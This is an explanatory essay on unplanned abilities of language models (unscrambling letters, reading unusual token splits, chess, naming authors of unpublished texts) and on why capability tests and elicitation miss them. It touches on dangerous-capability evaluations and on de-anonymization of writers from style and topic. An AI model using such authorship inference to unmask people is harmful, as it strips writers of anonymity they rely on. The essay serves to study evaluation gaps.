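# Abilities language models acquire without being trained for them, and why tests miss them

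## What it means for a model to have an ability it was not trained for

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has an unplanned ability when it can do something its developers neither aimed for nor built training material for. Users and researchers have found a number of these abilities by accident. Companies and governments rely on tests to learn what a model can do, including whether it could seriously help someone cause harm. Unplanned abilities matter for safety because people rarely write tests for abilities they do not suspect.

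In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters of every word in a sentence, including the first and last letters, and left only the number unchanged. The result began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna no duySan" and ended "gnclcinhi ish ifsrt nereg ecatkj nad ncedos raecer jroam". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, restored the whole sentence, which reported that the golfer Jon Rahm had won the Masters and with it his "first green jacket and second career major".

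A patient person could do the same with a pencil, but it is stranger that a language model can, because of how it takes in text.

### How a language model reads and learns

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which one common kind of tokenizer cuts into seven tokens: "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop.

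Most current models use a method called byte pair encoding. It starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats until the list of tokens reaches the size the developer wants. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The same text therefore always produces the same tokens, and this standard way of splitting it is called its canonical tokenization.

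The scrambled sentence now looks harder. "Tournament" is a common word, so its usual token or tokens appear in a great many training sentences. The tokenizer splits "ermtnoTuna" into short pieces with different numbers, and those numbers don't show that the two strings contain the same letters.

What the model does with tokens is predict the next one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters $\Theta$ (the numbers inside the network, up to a trillion or more of them) so as to maximise

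$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ in the training text and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model has in view. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training pushes up the probability of the token that really came next. The text doesn't need labels, so developers can use trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The formula doesn't specify any skill or subject. Training favors learning anything that makes the next token easier to predict, and unplanned abilities arise because developers don't choose what that includes.

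Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. It may well continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning, a later and much smaller stage, trains the model on pairs of requests and good responses until it answers. Developers usually add further stages that reward the model for answers people prefer, or for answers that pass a program's checks, such as correct mathematics and working code. They also train many models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, attributes much of the recent progress to these later stages and to extra computing when the model is used. A chain of thought lets a model unscramble altered text before answering.

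### Three meanings of "not trained for"

People use the phrase "not trained for" for claims of very different strength. Sometimes they mean only that the developer did not aim at the ability, as with in-context learning. Give a large model four English words with their French translations and then a fifth English word, and it supplies the French, with no change to its parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this ability as something that emerged in very large models. The training objective does not include it. But the web is full of pages that repeat a pattern, such as glossaries, price lists and exam papers with answers, and predicting the next token on such a page is practice at this skill. Training therefore probably taught it quite thoroughly, though developers did not intend it to. Developers now build products on in-context learning, so it would be odd to call it unplanned in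 a 2026 model.

A stronger claim is that no training material was made specifically for the ability, though the web contained examples. Reading scrambled text seems to fit this description. Cao and colleagues mention an internet meme about "typoglycemia", the idea that people can read words with jumbled letters as long as the first and last stay in place. Copies of the meme include jumbled text as a demonstration, so training data very likely contains some of it, along with many ordinary typing errors. Base64, which e-mail uses to encode attachments as plain letters and digits, is a similar case.

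Outsiders can seldom verify this second claim. Cao and colleagues list three possible causes of GPT-4's skill: a huge body of training text with various errors in it, the model's scale, and "denoising" exercises, in which a model learns to repair damaged text. If OpenAI used such exercises, the skill had dedicated training material and is much less surprising. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had used them, because they had no access to the model's internals or data. This is normal for commercial models, whose makers rarely publish what went into them.

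The claim is strongest when the form of the input never occurred in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) produced such input in *Broken Tokens?* by changing how words are split into tokens. A typical tokenizer has a single token for "cat" with the space before it. Its vocabulary also contains the space, "cat", "c" and "at" as separate tokens, so the same word can be spelled as space + "cat" or as space + "c" + "at". These are non-canonical tokenizations. They use valid tokens and spell the word correctly, but the tokenizer never produces them for that word. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Three instruction-tuned models still performed mostly well when given such sequences.

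No web page can have contained an example of non-canonical tokenization, because the difference arises only when the tokenizer splits text into tokens. The claim that a model was not trained for the ability is therefore much stronger here than for scrambled letters, where the training data may have included examples, or for in-context learning, where the claim is weakest.

Even a model that was never trained on unusual splits has seen the individual pieces before, and misspelled words on web pages break into similar pieces, so the model can treat an unusual split as a bad typing error. The claim that a model never saw such splits also holds only if its developer left the tokenizer alone during training. Zheng and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training its V3 model, to make it more robust to unusual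 splits. One therefore has to check the claim for each model.

### Having an ability and showing it

"Ability" needs to be defined as carefully as "trained". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Even if we leave open whether a language model can try to do anything, this account implies that a failure does not prove the ability is missing. A test score depends both on what the model can work out from the input and on what it then does with that information.

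Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether base models could read unusually split text and whether they could reply to it well. When requests were split into single characters, the replies were garbled. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear" and continued in that style. Anyone grading it would conclude that the model could not read the request. But when asked to repeat single words split in unusual ways, the base model Llama-3.1-8B got 90.8% right, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Both versions also appeared to mistake the unusual splits for misspellings. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split unusually, they did about as well as chance.

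Zheng and colleagues propose that a base model continues text in the style it finds, so it continues what looks like a misspelled request with more misspelled text, while instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently whatever the request looks like. This fits the results well. The experiment shows that the base model recognises the words, but it is less certain how much of the whole request the model understands, because repeating one word is much easier than following a paragraph.

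Even after instruction tuning, a model can still fail to express some of what it has learned. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) introduces the "inarticulate gap", which is a model's accuracy on a direct measure of its grammatical knowledge minus its accuracy when it has to state that knowledge through the chat interface. Across 101 languages and six model families, the gap was mostly positive. It was largest in languages with plenty of training data, perhaps because models have more knowledge of those languages to leave unexpressed. Base models also had the gap, so later training cannot be its only cause.

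A careful test can allow for some of this. Restoring a scrambled sentence is an unusual request, and Cao and colleagues worried that a model might fail only because it misunderstood the instruction. So they added the ordinary task of answering a question from evidence, such as which golfer won a tournament. They scrambled only the evidence. If a model fails to restore the sentence but answers the question correctly, it can read the scrambled text well enough, and its problem is with the instruction.

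A test can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. If the test's questions were in the training data, the model can recite the answers. Specialists call this data contamination, and Cao and colleagues tried to avoid it by taking their main set of sentences from news only a few months old.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, worked examples, tools, more room for a chain of thought, and sometimes further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model does with better elicitation. Nobody knows the best possible elicitation, so any gap researchers measure is a minimum.

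*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. In that work, on certain tasks in which a model acts through a series of steps, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version. The audit concludes that a statement about what a model can do, without a statement of how the testers elicited it, is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

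Researchers disagree about how far elicitation can go before it becomes teaching. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (direct intervention in the network's internal activity) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This distinction is clear but perhaps too strict. A little extra training may be enough to stop a model from refusing a task or putting correct answers in the wrong format, and it seems wrong to say that this training taught the model the task.

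The same work defines a capability as present when the average score over many questions $q$ and many prompts $p$ stays above some baseline $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau$$

where $m$ is the score of model $M$. For most purposes an average is sensible, since it keeps a lucky prompt from counting for too much. It fits less well with a dangerous capability evaluation, which is a test of whether a model could give serious help in causing harm, for example through cyberattacks. Someone who has found the one prompt that works can go on using it, however badly the model does with all the others.

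### Height and breadth

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a notation that helps specify what a test might miss. A claim about ability has the form $f|_A \approx g$, which means that the model $f$ performs like $g$, the skill in question, on inputs in the set $A$. Such a claim can be wrong about the ability's height, which is how demanding a $g$ the model can match (school arithmetic or research mathematics, for example), or about its breadth, which is how many kinds of input $A$ includes.

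Ordinary tests fix $A$ rather narrowly, with questions in clean standard text and answers in a prescribed form, often multiple choice. When GPT-4 picks out the right golfer from scrambled evidence, this is a discovery about breadth, because the model answers no better than it would from clean text but can use a kind of input that the standard test leaves out. A change of form that raises the score on the same problems is a discovery about height. For example, when Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits of long numbers, one model's score in addition and subtraction nearly doubled.

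People who worry about dangerous capabilities care mostly about how well a model can do a task, while its ability to read scrambled letters and odd encodings is mostly evidence of how many kinds of input it can handle. If testers overlooked whole kinds of input that a model could read, they may also have underestimated how well it can do the tasks they did test. But this is an argument by analogy, and it needs separate evidence.

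There is also a reasonable case that tests overstate what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which models do well on tests before release and worse in practice, because the tests are narrower and neater than real work and their questions sometimes appear in the training data. The same model's score may exaggerate how useful it is in an office and still understate what it can do for someone who knows how to elicit its abilities. The evidence may therefore support different answers to two questions about ordinary tests: whether they understate how high a model's abilities reach, and whether they understate how many kinds of input those abilities cover.

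## Abilities that users and researchers came upon: naming authors, playing chess, locating photographs

Kelsey Piper, an American journalist, tests new AI models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model from the company Anthropic, started getting the answer right. Piper described her tests in the magazine The Argument, under the title *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. One passage of only 125 words, the start of a column about a Ukrainian television comedy, was enough for Claude to name her. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did worse on the same texts:

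| Unpublished text by Piper | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a political column | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a pupil's writing | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | no guess given |
| College application essay | Piper | Piper | no guess given |

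Piper had never published a film review, and the college essay was about 15 years old. The ability also seems to have appeared suddenly. A week earlier, the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the film review to another writer, Elizabeth Sandifer.

To keep Claude from identifying her through her account details, Piper had switched off its memory of past chats and used incognito mode. She got the same result when she sent the text through the API, the interface that programmers use instead of the chat app, and so did a friend on his own computer. Saved settings did affect the answers for one reader who tried to repeat the test. Claude kept giving names from a list of favourite writers in those settings. Without the list, it repeatedly named Piper.

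Other writers soon tried this with their own work. The columnist Megan McArdle gave Claude shorter and shorter pieces of her unpublished writing. To identify her, Claude needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she began almost 20 years ago and 1,132 words of a later science fiction novel, according to the extract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026). It needed only 124 words for some passages of the eulogy she gave for her mother.

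Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). This is much weaker evidence, because Claude may have remembered the published book. The same article reports that Claude named Piper from 150-word snippets every time, but by her own account it needed about 500 words of the fantasy novel.

The most surprising replication came from Stevens (2026), a little-known blogger. *Claude knows who you are* reports that Claude reliably named him from two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online. His prompt also included some explanation in his own words, but he couldn't get Claude to identify him from the explanation alone. When he asked Claude directly about himself, it replied that it had no information about him.

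### What the anecdotes leave open

All of these people have published a fair amount under their own names. Piper also gave Claude passages by friends who have published little under theirs, and it failed to identify the writers. When given one friend's messages from a chat channel, it guessed two other people in the channel, one of them Piper.

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills takes this last result as a sign that Claude recognises the style of a small circle of writers and guesses its best-known member. Mills has posted online under a real name for over ten years, but Claude couldn't identify Mills even from a complete post that accidentally included the blog's title.

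This is a good objection, because the successes in Piper's article all come from her own writing. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" to every thoughtful essay from that circle would get a perfect score on her drafts without recognising anything particular to her. To rule this out, someone would have to give the model many texts by other people and count how often it wrongly names Piper. The guesses about her friends suggest that it sometimes does. However, Stevens is unlikely to be a default answer.

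Topic may also explain some of the identifications. Piper writes about politics and has written about education, so the subjects of the column and the progress report both narrowed the range of likely authors. The college essay was about competitive debating, and Piper thought this might have helped. Stevens's jiu-jitsu paragraphs are the best evidence that topic isn't the full explanation, but they are one text by one person. Nobody in these reports systematically counted failures.

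### Counting successes and failures

*AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) had already measured a related skill. It gave models one text and a set of others, and asked which of the others were by the same author. A model can do this without knowing who anyone is, because it only has to compare the texts. On about 50 machine-learning papers by five authors, GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time, compared with 18% for random guessing. When the researchers told it to ignore the topic and look at style, the figure fell to 53%. The model may have relied partly on subject matter, but with only ten target papers, the drop could also be chance.

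Wen and colleagues then made topic a misleading clue to authorship. They paired *Guardian* columns by the same author on different topics, and columns by different authors on the same topic. GPT-4 Turbo recognised only about half of the same-author pairs. When same-author pairs made up a quarter of the total, more than half of the pairs it called a match were by different authors.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, worked with much larger pools. They searched for reviews by the same person among the anonymous reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which number between 27,000 and 76,000 a year. A language model compared the candidates in tournament-style rounds. The top five included another review by the same person in 28% of cases, and the top 20 did in 44%. Random picks would succeed about 0.03% and 0.13% of the time.

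These results are far above chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. The reviewers' names are secret, so Zhang and Zhang relied on nine volunteers who checked 25 cases from their own reviews. The 44% rate comes from eleven hits in those 25 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to over 60%. On blog posts by 1,500 known authors, the method put a post by the right person in the top 20 in 94% of cases.

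Piper, by contrast, had seen a model name a person from memory, with no list to choose from. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on newer models. To keep models from simply remembering a text, they collected 18,677 texts that had never been public or had appeared after the models' training data ended. They gave each model a single text and a simple question, without web access or examples of anyone's writing.

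The largest set was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for ICML 2020, another machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. One of the researchers, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part alone so that nobody else saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 22%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, for 5%.

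Piper and Mills described opposite ends of the same pattern, in which the model identifies prolific or widely read writers far more often than others. On the discussion site Reddit, Fable 5.2 found the username behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people with no recent posts there. When given new short stories and novel excerpts, it named the writer of 4% of those by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all those by people with more than 10,000 ratings there.

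The models could also predict their own success. Researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon how well they knew a name or username, and the models then identified only 1 to 4% of texts by people they had rated as unknown. Stevens's experience, in which Claude denied knowing him and then named him, therefore looks like an exception.

The study also gives some idea of how often a model defaults to a famous name. On the public texts, when Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident. A model that attributed every essay to the best-known member of a circle of writers should be confidently wrong much more often, unless it reported low confidence in its guesses.

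### Style or subject matter

Models' explanations are weak evidence of which clues they use. ChatGPT's explanation to Piper was that her college essay was clearly by someone who would end up explaining complex policy ideas. She concluded that such reasons are made up after the fact, and experiments that change the text are better evidence.

Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of 34 new research papers and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model read the full text and had to name an author, it succeeded for 76%. Knowing who works on what therefore explains a good part of the success with research papers. Reviewers are also easier to identify when they cite their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who did this and 17% of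 those who did not.

Wording matters too. The researchers had a model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. On private reviews, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Models seem to use whatever clues a text contains, and the mix of style and subject differs between kinds of text. The reports that treat the ability as pure recognition of style are probably wrong in most cases, though they may be right about Stevens's.

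Signed writing is all over the web, and a model that has learned how a particular person writes can better predict the next token of that person's posts, which would explain the ability. Another of the experiments fits this explanation. Opus 5.5 wrote two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, given only the username and the forum. The researchers then asked the same model who had written them. It attributed at least one of the two imitations to the right user for 45% of the users it knew and had identified from real comments, and for none of the users it neither knew nor had identified. This suggests that the model stores something like a profile of people whose writing appeared often in its training data.

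Author naming therefore belongs with scrambled text and base64. The web supplied examples of all three, and as far as outsiders can tell, the developer made none. There is no sign that Anthropic wanted its models to name authors, and they sometimes refuse. Fable 5.2 left 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments unanswered through the API and 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A tester who used only Claude Code would have underestimated the ability.

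Models can also recognise writing by other models. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas and the wording of a text. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of a sample of 860 documents, while the best models of late 2026 got both right for 91%. Earlier researchers had concluded that simply asking a language model was a poor way to detect AI text, which was true of the models they had but stopped being true after about two years. When naming the company whose model wrote a text, models again do best on writers they have probably read most. Opus 5.5 named the correct company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts by models from eight other companies.

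### Chess, and an explanation in an appendix

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Within days people discovered that it could play chess about as well as a skilled human. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes a program that connected the model to a chess website. The program gave the model the moves so far in PGN, the standard notation for recording games, and took its continuation as the next move.

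The model played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one, even in games that reached positions never seen online. It beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4, though stronger in most other ways, could not play a full game against him without making illegal moves.

The model sometimes played badly because it was still predicting text. In one joke opening, White brings out the king on the second move, which is a terrible idea. Carlini's model replied by bringing out its own king, presumably because people who play this opening are usually not serious and their opponents join in.

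Carlini also gave the model chess puzzles, then repeated them with an absurd but legal series of moves leading to the same position. The model did only half as well on the second version. Carlini could not tell whether the absurd moves made the game look like one between weak players, so that weak moves became the likely continuation, or whether they confused whatever internal record of the board the model keeps.

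He thought people should be very surprised that a model "designed to just write English text" could do any of this, and he had no real explanation. He guessed that most games people post online are good ones, so predicting the next move usually means predicting a good one.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes the many funny videos of ChatGPT making one illegal move after another, but reports that with the right prompt it could play at a rating of around 1000. A note added to the post later puts GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800 to 2000 on the Elo scale, the usual chess rating system, where 1800 is the level of a strong club player.

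In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight set 13 language models against the chess program Stockfish on its easiest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that all of them did badly except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which surprisingly held its own.

A week later Dynomight had a partial explanation (Willison, 2024). GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct when the prompt included three examples of correct answers and had the model repeat all the moves of the game before choosing the next one. Repeating the moves may help the model work out where the pieces are. GPT-4o evidently had much of the ability already, but the chat format had kept it from showing.

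Ordinary use fails to reveal that a model can play chess, but the ability may not have been unplanned. Willison also quotes an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper OpenAI published in December 2023. The appendix says that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and that these were "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher". Someone at OpenAI had therefore chosen the games by the strength of the players, presumably because they wanted the model to learn good moves.

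The appendix covers only GPT-4, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct seems likely to have been trained on similar data, because it came from the same company and played at roughly the level of the filter. Willison adds that no other company's model had played chess well by November 2024, which also points to OpenAI's data.

If this is right, training material was selected for chess, and the ability was much less accidental than it looked. The explanation had been public for eleven months before Dynomight's test, but Hackaday still assumed that language models had trained on "some chess-adjacent texts" at most.

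The special data do not explain everything, though, because GPT-4 certainly had them and still kept making illegal moves against Carlini. The ability probably comes from the training data, and the chat format is probably why so many people missed it.

Newer models are still uneven at chess. As of July 2026, even the best language model in one comparison lost up to 8.5% of its games by trying an illegal move, and weaker frontier models lost up to about a third of theirs that way. People who have properly learned the rules seldom try illegal moves, and the same generation of models was already doing advanced mathematics.

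### Where a photograph was taken

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasons. Users soon noticed that it could often tell where a photograph was taken, even when the photograph showed no famous landmark. The ability was less surprising than many of them thought, because the web is full of pictures with place names in their captions, and computer scientists had been building programs to locate photographs since at least 2008.

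Impressive guesses were also easy to misinterpret. A photo file can contain the coordinates of the place, and a chatbot may have access to its user's approximate location or search the web for a matching picture. A tester has to rule out all of these before concluding that the model recognised the landscape, just as Piper had to rule out her account details.

### How far a case report can go

A few trials can be enough to prove that an ability exists. With thousands of possible writers, a correct name is unlikely to be a lucky guess, so once Piper had ruled out a leak from her account, a handful of correct answers on unpublished texts was strong evidence that Claude could recognise at least one writer. Case reports also take little effort, and they come from people with material that professional testers would not normally have, such as a columnist's old love story or a well-known journalist's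 college essay.

User reports are a poor guide to how common or reliable an ability is, because people rarely write about attempts that fail. Desai and colleagues tested Reddit comments by 860 users, and Fable 5.2 named 26% of the users at least once. If all 860 had tried this on themselves and only those it named had posted about it, the public would have read more than 200 alarming stories and heard nothing from the other 600 or so.

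Measuring reliability also takes repeated trials. When the researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, it was right all five times for 25% of them and wrong all five times for 63%. Results varied for the remaining 12% or so, and a user who tried one of those comments once could have seen the model either succeed or fail.

Case reports are weakest at explaining where an ability came from. Carlini understood the model well and designed clever tests for it, but his best guess was still that good games happen to be common online. He could not have learned that OpenAI had filtered games by rating just by playing against the model, because that required knowing what was in the training data.

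## Controlled tests with scrambled letters and split words

To measure how well an ability holds up over hundreds of questions, researchers ask a model the same questions in ordinary and altered form and compare the scores. They have mostly used two alterations. One shuffles the letters within words, which changes both the text and its tokens. The other splits words into unusual tokens, which changes the sequence of numbers the model receives but not the text.

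### Shuffled letters

Cao and colleagues called their tests Scrambled Bench. They took most of the material from RealtimeQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about each week's news. To avoid data contamination, they chose recent questions, from March to August 2023. Each question comes with evidence that should contain the answer. They removed 73 questions whose evidence was inadequate, which left 346 for question answering. For the other task, restoring scrambled text, they used 418 pieces of evidence.

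The mildest scrambling left the first and last letters of each word in place, as in the internet meme. A harsher version left only the first letter in place, and the harshest shuffled all the letters. None of the versions changed numerals.

To score the restored sentences, the researchers used edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removes:

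$$\text{recovery rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance after recovery}}{\text{edit distance before recovery}}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign.) A model scores 0 if it repeats the scrambled sentence unchanged, and below 0 if its attempt is even further from the original. With all letters shuffled, the average sentence was about 135 edits away from the original. GPT-4 reduced this to 5.5, a recovery rate of just under 96%.

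Question answering needs a different correction, because a well-informed model can often guess the answer to a news question without reading the evidence. To find out how often, the researchers replaced the letters in the evidence with random ones. GPT-4 still got 62.1% right, though blind guessing among four options would give only 25%. Their measure, relative performance gain, treats this score as zero:

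$$\text{relative performance gain} = \frac{A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{random letters}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{random letters}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy with each kind of evidence. GPT-4 scored 97.7% with the original evidence and 93.4% with every word fully scrambled. Its relative performance gain was therefore 31.2 points out of a possible 35.6, or 87.8%. Dividing one accuracy by the other would have given 96%, which counts the lucky and well-informed guesses as reading.

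| Model | Recovery, first and last letters kept | Recovery, all letters shuffled | Relative performance gain, all letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.8% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4% | 18.6% | 57.8% |
| Falcon-180b | 82.7% | below 0 | 28.4% |
| Llama-2-70b | 71.3% | below 0 | 34.3% |

All five models did fairly well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but this kind of scrambling destroys little information. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) argues that few English words become identical when their inner letters are scrambled, and that those that do, such as "form" and "from", usually occur in contexts different enough to tell them apart.

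The models differed much more under full scrambling. Falcon-180b's and Llama-2-70b's attempts to restore the sentences were further from the originals than the scrambled versions were, but both models could still make some use of scrambled evidence when they only had to answer a question.

Tokens are probably not the only obstacle. ByT5-xxl, an older and weaker model, reads text byte by byte instead of using a conventional tokenizer, so it has direct access to the letters of every word. Its relative performance gain on fully scrambled evidence was only 2.4%, so access to the letters evidently isn't enough for a model to recover the original word.

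GPT-4's lead grew on harder material. On DREAM, a set of questions about longer dialogues, its relative performance gain was 81.5%, compared with 29.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Arithmetic questions were the exception, at 30% for GPT-4, though there were only a few dozen of them.

The researchers also tried math word problems with five answer options, and let the models reason in writing. When they fully scrambled the problem but not the worked examples before it, GPT-4 fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9% and text-davinci-003 from 46.9% to 26.8%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Differences of a few points mean little here, since GPT-4 did better than on clean text, scoring 74.0%, when a fifth of the words in the problems and examples were scrambled.

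A written chain of thought can help with such problems. In one published example, GPT-4 wrote out the unscrambled problem before solving it. But it does not seem to need this step for simpler questions. In the published question-answering examples, it replied with only the chosen option, so it must have extracted the meaning of the scrambled evidence without writing anything down first.

*Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of three Llama models and found that removing the surrounding words made little difference to how well the models rebuilt a long word whose inner letters were shuffled. This suggests that GPT-4 may not be guessing most of the words from the rest of the sentence. In *See the Text* (2025), the best of several small models restored only 12.5% of single scrambled words, but these models were far weaker than GPT-4, so the result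 doesn't show how much the sentence helps.

### Typing errors in newer models

If GPT-4 could read fully scrambled sentences in 2023, a few typing errors should hardly trouble a model from 2026. But they do. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one word in ten, either by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. They averaged the results over four tests of reading, common sense and math:

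| Model | Clean text | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without written reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with written reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |

The most likely explanation for much of this loss is that the errors also changed numbers. A scrambled word still contains all its letters, which usually spell only one word. But if a typing error turns 48 into 84 in a math problem, the result is still a valid number, and nobody can tell what the original was. A model that reads the altered problem correctly will get the wrong answer. Cao and colleagues had avoided this by leaving numerals unchanged.

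Zhu and colleagues tested this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers. Among problems the models had solved in clean text, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap affected a numeral, compared with 33% when it did not. Of the three predictors of failure they tested together, only whether a swap affected a numeral was significant.

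Lost information can't fully explain the errors, because a third of the answers went wrong even when the numerals were intact. These small models evidently have trouble reading swapped letters. The researchers had no access to the inner workings of GPT-5.4, so it is only a reasonable guess that damaged numbers explain most of its losses too.

It is more puzzling that GPT-5.4 lost more when it reasoned in writing, since one would expect reasoning to help a model notice and repair errors. The researchers tested the OpenAI models on small samples, so the difference may be partly chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that a chain of thought always helps with altered text.

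In other languages, too, typos hurt math more than simpler tasks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen models fell from about 40% to about 27% on multilingual math problems with the most typos. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even OLMo models, which are trained mostly on English, lost less than ten points.

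These results show that a score can drop either because the model cannot read the altered text or because the text no longer contains the answer. They are consistent with the finding that GPT-4 can read scrambled text.

### The same text in unusual tokens

Changing only the tokens removes this ambiguity, because every letter and digit stays the same. A word of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so there are up to $2^{n-1}$ ways to split the word, or eight for "time". Some splits are invalid because they contain pieces that aren't in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but the possibilities for each word multiply across a sentence. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 model, an average Tamil sentence in one translation test has roughly $10^{72}$ valid token sequences, and the model normally sees only one of them in training.

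Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of non-canonical tokenization. Random splits broke the usual tokens into smaller valid tokens, with every possible split of a token equally likely. Character-level splits made every letter a separate token. The team ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 tests, ranging from school science and trivia to math and reading comprehension.

They reported retention, which is the score on altered text divided by the score on ordinary text. Averaged over all the tests, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B retained 93.4% with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B retained 87.7% and 79.4%, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B retained 73.1% and 62.0%. In general, the more pieces the researchers cut the text into, the worse the models did.

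The ranking of the three models in retention matches their ranking in ordinary accuracy, which suggests that stronger models cope better. Three models from three companies are weak evidence for this, since they differ in many other ways. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, provide better evidence because they compared models of different sizes from the same family. They gave the models GSM8K problems one character at a time:

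| Model | Usual tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

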